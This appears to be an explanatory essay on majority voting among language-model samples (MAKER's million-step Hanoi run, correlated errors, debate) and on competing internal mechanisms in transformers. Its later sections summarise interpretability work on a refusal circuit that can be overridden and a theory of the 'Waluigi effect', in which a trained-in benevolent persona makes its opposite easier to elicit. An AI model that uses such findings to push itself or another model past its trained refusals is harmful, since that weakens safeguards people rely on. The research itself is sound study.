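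## Voting on every step of a million-step task

A program can choose an output by running a whole model several times on the same question and taking a vote among the answers. A router inside a language model, by contrast, picks experts once for each token and does not check the result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to make more than a million puzzle moves in a row without a mistake. Each competing process in MAKER is a fresh call to the same model, and the output is the next move.

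The task is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more. A small error rate is enough to cause this. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of making 1,000 correct moves in a row, and practically no chance of making a million.

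### One move per call

In MAKER, each model call returns a single move and the resulting position. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a method that solves the puzzle. The method is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The program collects answers to the same prompt until one is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

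Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. They first measured several models' error rates on a random sample of steps and used those rates to predict the cost of a full run. The predicted cost for gpt-4.1-mini was thousands of dollars lower than for any other proprietary model. A reasoning model with a higher price per token would have cost more even if it had made no mistakes and needed no votes.

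The program discarded every answer that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, and requested a new one. An earlier version had tried to repair badly formatted answers, but these often came from confused reasoning. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones.

### Why a lead of three was enough

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for the vote. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and this sequence has probability

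p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w.

Swapping every vote in the sequence gives one in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the right answer is also (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win overall. One of the two answers must win eventually, which gives

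chance of the right outcome = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99, the results for the whole puzzle are:

| Lead needed (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected errors in the run | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

The model's short answers were more accurate than this. With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes would leave about one expected error over a million steps, and a lead of three would leave about 0.001.

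The rule is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test compares two hypotheses, here "A is right" and "B is right", and stops as soon as the evidence for one of them is strong enough. A vote for A is p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is right as if B is right. At p = 0.99, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is right by 99, and each vote for B divides them by 99. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the lead matters. Stopping at a lead of three means stopping when the odds reach 99³, or 970,299 to 1.

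Wald's test needs fewer observations on average than any other test with the same error rates, because it takes extra samples only in close cases. At p = 0.99, reaching a lead of three takes an average of 3.06 votes per step. Taking the majority of five votes at each step would result in about ten expected errors in the run instead of one.

A longer task needs a larger lead, but the lead grows slowly. If a task has s steps and the designer accepts an average of ε errors, k must be at least about

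ln(s/ε) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.99, one more vote of lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so it pays for a task 99 times as long. The model's accuracy matters much more. These are the leads that give a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without an error:

| Accuracy of one sample | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

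### When more votes make the result worse

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result in 1785 for a fixed number of voters who choose between a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is more than 50% likely to be right, and they vote independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 73% with nine, and about 98% with 101.

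If each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that larger groups are less accurate. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, majorities in the same groups are right 35%, 27% and about 2% of the time. MAKER's rule has the same weakness. At that accuracy, the right answer wins 23% of the time if the rule requires a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time if it requires a lead of ten.

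With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough vote almost always picks the right answer if it is the most likely one. If 40% of samples are right and the rest divide equally among three wrong answers, more votes help. But if 45% agree on the same wrong answer, more votes make that answer almost certain to win.

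MAKER met this condition because the prompt contained the solution method. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) acknowledges that the system carried out a known plan. In a smaller test, Meyerson and colleagues also let agents vote on how to divide a problem. This version correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and reached the 95% target for six-digit numbers. Most plans are harder to vote on because two good plans may not match word for word.

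The steps must also be small. At p = 0.99, a sample of 1,000 moves is entirely correct only about once in 23,000 attempts, and nearly all the wrong samples differ from one another, so no answer gains a lead. The expected amount of computation therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The formula also assumes that all steps are about equally hard. If one step in the million had p = 0.6, voting with a required lead of three would get that step right only 77% of the time, so the whole run would succeed at most 77% of the time. Hanoi moves are much the same throughout the puzzle, but a software project may have a few decisions that are far harder than the rest.

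### Errors that several samples share

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. This fits independence, but the sample covered only 1% of the puzzle and could easily have missed a few bad steps. In the full run, when the researchers counted long and repaired answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two that independence predicts. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors.

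The worst case, step 10,241, took 18 votes. In two wrong answers that the researchers printed, the model had read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Both answers made the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate candidates. This split helped the right answer, which might have needed even more votes to win if the two wrong answers had counted as one.

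Most of the model's other mistakes were probably random slips. For a version of the puzzle with relabelled disks, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes failures to many small random errors instead of a breakdown in reasoning. That experiment examined long answers, not repeated samples of one step, so it only indirectly supports the idea that the errors are independent.

Repeated sampling helps much less when a model lacks knowledge or judgement. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median estimated correlation between the samples' errors was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single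 sample.

Different models were less alike, with an average correlation of about 0.6, but that still limits how much voting can reduce errors. In Li and Hai's simplified model, if each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an infinitely large committee is wrong about 14% of the time. If the voters were independent, the error rate would fall to zero as the committee grew.

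Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the same loss as a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.18, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

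The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% in a simulation with independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with the human majority may have a defensible answer. But the best judge also matched or beat the panel on two other sets of questions. To use the best judge alone, a designer first needs test questions with known answers to identify it.

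Tests with a single correct option give similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not show which model that was.

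### Voting against debate

If models share so many errors, discussion might help them find flaws in one another's answers. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read the other answers and answer again. After one or more rounds, they usually vote.

Choi and colleagues compared this with a vote on the agents' first answers. They used five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives average accuracy when all the agents could read each other's answers.

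| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate beat a single agent in most of these comparisons, but voting without debate did better and used less computation. The difference between voting and debate was largest in arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 76% after two rounds of debate.

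Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent treats each answer it reads as one more piece of evidence. Suppose each agent starts with three points for the right answer and two for the wrong one, which gives it a 60% chance of answering correctly. It then reads five answers, of which three are right on average. This brings its expected points to six against four, so its chance is still 60% on average. That chance is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The agents become more alike without becoming more accurate on average, so the final vote loses some of the benefit of independence.

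The agents in this model count answers without judging the arguments, so the model leaves out the main reason for having a debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares it with a rival theory in which debate can provably beat a majority vote under certain conditions. Which theory applies depends on whether good arguments persuade agents more often than bad ones.

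Comparisons that give each method equal compute mostly favour voting over debate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a formula by which a two-round debate among five agents uses as many tokens as 20 separate samples, if half of a sample's tokens are its answer. It also reviewed nine earlier studies and found that, of 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, 53 showed no advantage over repeated sampling. In a new experiment where both methods used the same number of tokens, debate scored 1.5 percentage points below voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that three agents debating for three rounds did no better than a vote of nine samples. On common-sense questions, the vote was 2.3 points ahead.

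Agents have more reason to discuss a question when each holds different evidence, because none could work out the answer from its own prompt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this case too, but the debating agents scored below random guessing. The group held the necessary information, but the agents still had to share and combine it.

Agents that discuss a question also need a rule for ending the discussion. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had three agents either vote after several rounds or continue until enough of them agreed. With the small model Llama 3 8B, consensus was 1.3 to 4.9 points better on three tests of knowledge. Voting was 13.2 points better on average on three tests of reasoning, but on one of them the difference was only 0.2 points. The voting groups also talked for longer, 3.4 rounds against 1.4, so the comparison does not isolate the effect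 of the decision rule. When agents could approve as many answers as they liked, they approved so many that 59% of the votes produced no decision.

Model size may also matter. On the legal questions in *L-MAD* (2026), voting worked better than consensus for models with about 8 billion parameters, which tended to adopt the first or most common argument even when it was wrong. Consensus generally worked better for models with 30 billion or more. Most of the evidence against debate comes from small models, so it may not hold for the strongest current ones.

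### Votes between goals

All of MAKER's samples serve the same goal, so outvoting one doesn't sacrifice a separate goal. When processes have different goals, their votes have no right answer to converge on. Suppose four of a robot's processes vote to explore and a fifth votes to recharge, each according to its own goal. None of these votes is mistaken, so Condorcet's theorem does not apply, and collecting more votes only confirms that more processes vote to explore.

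MAKER's rule would make matters worse for the fifth process. If the arbiter drew voters at random and acted on the first vote, the robot would recharge 20% of the time. If it waited for a lead of three, the formula above gives recharging a chance of 0.008/0.520, or 1.5%, and a lead of five reduces that to 0.1%. The rule works in a puzzle because wrong samples are rare and usually outvoted by chance on a single step, but here it would starve the recharging process, which is in the minority at every step until the battery is flat.

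Votes weighted by urgency, like those that steer a vehicle in DAMN, can prevent this if the processes measure urgency on the same scale. Rankings alone are not enough, and Arrow's theorem limits what any rule based on them can achieve. A designer can also change the number of votes an action needs. Li and Hai did this for decisions that do have right answers, requiring more approvals when a wrong approval was more harmful. They also allowed for shared errors. Together, these changes reduced losses by 15.7% compared with a simple majority, and most of the gain came from taking the harm into account.

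When the robot's battery is low, one vote could be enough to send it to the charger. The arbiter could still use repeated samples to settle a factual question, such as whether the remaining charge will last for another trip. The designer would have to decide how much risk of a flat battery to accept for a longer exploration.

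## How tendencies inside a language model settle the next word

Each answer that MAKER counted as one vote came from a model whose components had already competed over every word. They raised the scores of some candidates and lowered the scores of others, and the model added up these effects to settle on a single next word. A router may choose which experts run, but no component chooses between their effects.

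### From a shared vector to one word

Each layer of a language model has two parts that add to a token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents it. An attention block contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. A feed-forward network, or a set of experts, then processes the information at the current position. If the hidden state is x, the attention block adds a and the feed-forward network adds m, the layer passes on

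x + a + m.

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a table of learned numbers. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. A formula called softmax then gives each token a probability proportional to e^z, where z is its logit. The program that runs the model takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities.

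The model adds its components' outputs together, so a researcher can multiply each output by the same table to calculate how much it contributes to each logit. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit of "Apple", another adds 3 to the logit of "Google", and there are no other candidates. "Google" then has a probability of e³/(e² + e³), or 73%. If a third head subtracts 2 from the logit of "Google", the probability of "Apple" rises to 73%, even though its logit is still 2.

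This accounting is approximate. The rescaling depends on the whole hidden state, so the other components affect how much each contribution counts. Later components also take earlier ones' output as input, so switching off one head can change what many others do.

### Adding logits and drawing lots

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b. Statisticians call the weighted version of this rule logarithmic pooling. If two processes give option o the probabilities P₁(o) and P₂(o), the pooled probability is proportional to

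P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂,

where the weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1. Linear pooling averages the probabilities themselves. A system can achieve the same result by drawing one process at random, with chances equal to the weights, and letting that process choose.

The two rules can favour different options, as in this example with equal weights:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
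| Process B | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Linear pooling | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.29 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

For the last row, the square root of 0.70 × 0.01 is 0.084, and the square root of 0.29 × 0.29 is 0.29. Dividing by the total of 0.457 gives the probabilities.

Under linear pooling, 71% of the system's choices are options that one process almost rules out. Logarithmic pooling, which multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them, favours option 3, which both processes accept. Unlike averaging, it can give an option a higher probability than either process does. If the model adds the two sets of logits without halving them, option 3's probability rises further, to 0.86. Like the summed Q-values in Pac-Boy, added logits can favour a compromise that no process ranks first.

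Logarithmic pooling also lets one process nearly veto an option. Suppose process A gives two options equal chances, and process B gives the first a chance of one in a million. The first option gets 25% under linear pooling and 0.1% under logarithmic pooling. A probability of exactly 0 would veto the option completely, but softmax never produces a 0 from finite logits.

### Recalled facts against stated ones

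Researchers have closely measured how a fact the model learned in training competes with a false statement in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google".

In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, copying won on 96% of 10,000 prompts. The researchers calculated how much each component contributed to the logits of the true and false words, and found that attention heads in the later layers mattered most. Several heads raised the false word's logit. Two others supplied about 70% of the total push in the opposite direction. These two also took information from the false word but, like the third head in the Apple example, they lowered its logit rather than raising the true word's.

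To test this, Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five. The true answer then won in 50% of cases instead of 4%. Switching both heads off reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, boosting three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the basic result but found limits to it. Even without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. The researchers removed the unsuitable prompts and still reproduced the main findings on both models. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, similar interventions raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The researchers could not tell whether the mechanism is spread over more heads in this model or whether their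 method missed the important ones.

Rewording the prompt was about as effective as changing the heads. When the prompt ended with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, instead of repeating the sentence, GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50%. Boosting the two heads as well raised it to 64% and cut the false answers to 4%. In the remaining third of cases the model predicted some other word, so suppressing one candidate does not determine which other candidate the model will predict.

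The two heads seem to suppress copying in general, not just the copying of falsehoods. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that contained true statements and found that strengthening such heads could also suppress the correct answer. The two heads favoured the facts in the earlier experiment because the word available for copying was always false.

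Some heads reverse their effect depending on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off individual heads in the model Gemma-2b. Switching off one head raised the probability of the prompt's false answer by 0.13 when the false claim was a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when a paragraph supported the claim. Two of the four most influential heads showed this kind of reversal.

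Adding more interventions can also reduce their combined effect. In the paragraph test, the correct answer had a probability of 0.03. Changing the most helpful component raised this to 0.12, and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to each change altering the input of later components. They therefore run the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few heads that had a consistent effect in several kinds of conflict, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs, so no correction depends on what the others have changed. In most tests, this worked better than earlier methods.

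Whether a model answers from memory or follows a false statement in its prompt can depend on how the prompt is worded and on unrelated text within it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models, mainly on the capitals of countries. In Qwen3-14B, the share of answers from memory differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence that began with "Of course". In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some other models, the same text lowered that share by up to 39 percentage points.

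Larger models generally relied more on memory, but in some cases where the prompt seemed to override memory, the model had no remembered answer to override. The smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues checked for this by measuring what each model recalled without a conflicting prompt.

### A default refusal and a familiar name

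A model's tendency to answer a question can also compete with its tendency to reply that it has no answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this competition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They trained an easier-to-interpret replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million features, which are units that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a person or a kind of request. For each prompt, they mapped which features strengthened or weakened others. They then changed those features in the original model to check whether its behaviour matched the map.

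Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model did not recognise. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" pushed it harder towards an apology. The "can't answer" features appear to be active by default whenever the model answers as an assistant. When the model was given a sentence about Batkin to continue, without the assistant format, it invented an answer, pickleball.

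When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model answered correctly. This resembles the basal ganglia, which hold back actions by default until a strong enough signal lifts the inhibition.

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited these features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes responded with a word such as "Hypothetical".

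The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A familiar name is useful evidence that the model can answer correctly, but the model can recognise a person without having learned the fact that a user wants.

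The circuit explains only part of the behaviour. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published come from these successes. The results are good evidence that this mechanism exists, but not that it accounts for most invented answers.

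### When every member gains

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) ask when combining subagents benefits all of them. They model each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and measure its welfare from an outcome by its log score, the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because training a language model maximises the log probability of the training text.

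A subagent with distribution Pᵢ gains from joining a pool P if its average log score is higher when outcomes follow P than when they follow Pᵢ. In the example with three options, processes A and B each score −0.65 alone, −1.69 under logarithmic pooling and −2.12 under linear pooling. Both therefore lose by pooling under either rule, even though logarithmic pooling favours the option that both accept.

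Under linear pooling, at least one member must lose if the members have different distributions. The weighted sum of their gains equals their average uncertainty minus the pool's uncertainty, minus a term for how far the pool is from each member. The first difference is negative because mixing different distributions makes the pool more uncertain than its members are on average, and the last term can only lower the sum further.

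Logarithmic pooling has the same problem if there are only two outcomes. If member i gives the first outcome a probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the member's gain is

(x − xᵢ) × ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

With two members, the pooled probability x always lies between their probabilities. If these are 0.6 and 0.9 and the weights are equal, the pool gives 0.79, so the first member gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If the members favour different outcomes, both lose.

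With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. This happens in the following example, which uses a construction from the paper with equal weights:

| | Shared favourite | A's second choice | B's second choice | Each member's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.333 |
| B alone | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −0.333 |
| Linear pooling | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 | −0.561 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.204 |

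Each member nearly rules out the other's second choice, which leaves more probability for the favourite they share. But Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups of subagents, no positive weights let every member gain. They also prove that a member can gain while one of its own parts loses, much as a person might benefit from a project that leaves too little time for sleep.

These gains from pooling do not necessarily come from cooperation, because a subagent can also raise its score on this measure of welfare by becoming more decisive. If process A ignored B and always chose its own favourite, it would score ln 0.899 = −0.106, which is better than its score in the pool.

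### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues also use the model to explain the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a desirable trait, such as helpfulness, reportedly makes it easier to push into the opposite trait. They call the benevolent persona Luigi and its opponent Waluigi, after two video game characters, and treat both as members of a logarithmic pool.

Their theorem concerns a case in which Luigi's weight rises but the pool as a whole hardly changes. If Luigi's extra push is larger than the permitted change, either components that oppose Luigi must gain weight or components that support it must lose weight to offset the push.

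Suppose each unit of weight on Luigi raises the log-odds of a helpful answer over a hostile one by 2, and each unit on Waluigi lowers them by 2. Increasing Luigi's weight by 0.1 then raises the log-odds by 0.2. Increasing Waluigi's weight by 0.1 would cancel this, with the 0.2 of added weight taken from a neutral component. But the log-odds would also stay the same if Waluigi's weight didn't change, a mildly helpful component with an effect of 1 per unit lost 0.2 of weight, and the neutral component gained 0.1.

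The paper also concludes that Waluigi must grow in a special case where it is the only opponent and no other component loses weight. These conditions can't all hold, because the weights must add up to 1. If Luigi gains weight and no other component loses any, Waluigi must shrink. Waluigi can grow if the weight comes from neutral components, as in the first version of the example.

A second theorem compares two ways of making a bad outcome less likely, under the same small limit on how much the model can change. Bringing out the badly behaved persona (Waluigi) and then suppressing it reduces the probability more than only reinforcing the well-behaved one (Luigi). In practice, a developer would need to find a component that reliably produces the bad behaviour and suppress it without strengthening others that do the same.

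Both results are theorems about probability distributions, and Lee and colleagues present them as a theoretical baseline. They say the personas are names for directions in the model and need not correspond to any identifiable circuit. Real training also changes a network's parameters directly rather than reweighting a fixed set of personas, and developers usually want the overall behaviour to change. An experiment could test the first theorem by strengthening one persona during training while limiting the overall change, then measuring whether the opposite persona also became stronger.

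### Vetoes and contracts

A designer could also require consent, so that a system changes course only if no process objects. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* gives a reason to take such systems seriously. According to the summary in the follow-up, *Why Not Subagents?*, a market of traders who each maximise their own utility cannot be exploited, even though the market as a whole does not maximise a utility function.

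Suppose a robot has two processes, A, which prefers the river road, and B, which prefers the town road. A vetoes a switch from the river road to the town road, and B vetoes the reverse, so the robot stays on whichever road it started on. The robot is not indifferent between the roads, because A would still veto a switch to the town road if that road were slightly smoother. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Nobody can exploit the robot through a series of switches that leaves every process worse off, because each process vetoes any switch that would harm it.

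But vetoes can waste opportunities. Suppose one kind of switch gives A 5 points and takes 1 from B, while an equally common kind takes 1 from A and gives B 5. Each process vetoes the kind that hurts it, so neither gains anything. If they agreed in advance to accept both kinds, each could expect 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 points per opportunity. *Why Not Subagents?* uses this idea in its reply, arguing that subagents can use contracts to fill the gaps in their joint preferences. The system then behaves more like a single agent with one utility function.

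Contracts need enforcement, because a process that loses from a particular switch must still keep the agreement. The effort of making one may outweigh the benefit. Two processes may also fail to agree if they hide how much an outcome matters to them, even when a deal would benefit both.

A transformer has no veto procedure. The outputs of all its components are summed, so several moderate contributions toward a word can outweigh one strong contribution against it. The closest equivalent to a veto is a very large negative contribution to the word's logit.

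### Whether the parts are agents

We can describe a system's choices as those of a committee even if no committee causes them. A person might refuse to switch between two roads because they lack information or because comparing the roads would take too long, and neither explanation requires separate agents inside the person.

Probability distributions are even easier to divide. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros can be split into two or any larger number of different subagents. For example, a model that gives three words the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is equivalent to an equal logarithmic pool of (0.77, 0.18, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and also to one of (0.83, 0.04, 0.13) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Nobody can tell from the model's output which of these pairs exists inside it, or whether either does.

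Treating probabilities as preferences is also debatable. A weather forecaster who predicts a 90% chance of rain doesn't necessarily want rain. Lee and colleagues follow a theory called active inference, in which an agent favours the outcomes it predicts and acts to bring them about. The theory's assumption is easier to defend for a whole language model, whose predictions determine what it writes, than for one of its components, which only changes the probabilities of different words.

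Experiments on a model's internals can provide better evidence than its output, because researchers can change a component and observe what happens. The "can't answer" features have a fairly clear role, but a component can have a role without having a goal, as an automatic brake does. To show that a component is an agent, a researcher would need evidence that it pushes towards the same result in different contexts and finds another way to reach it when the usual way is blocked. The heads in Gemma-2b that switched which result they promoted fail the first test, and none of these experiments included the second.
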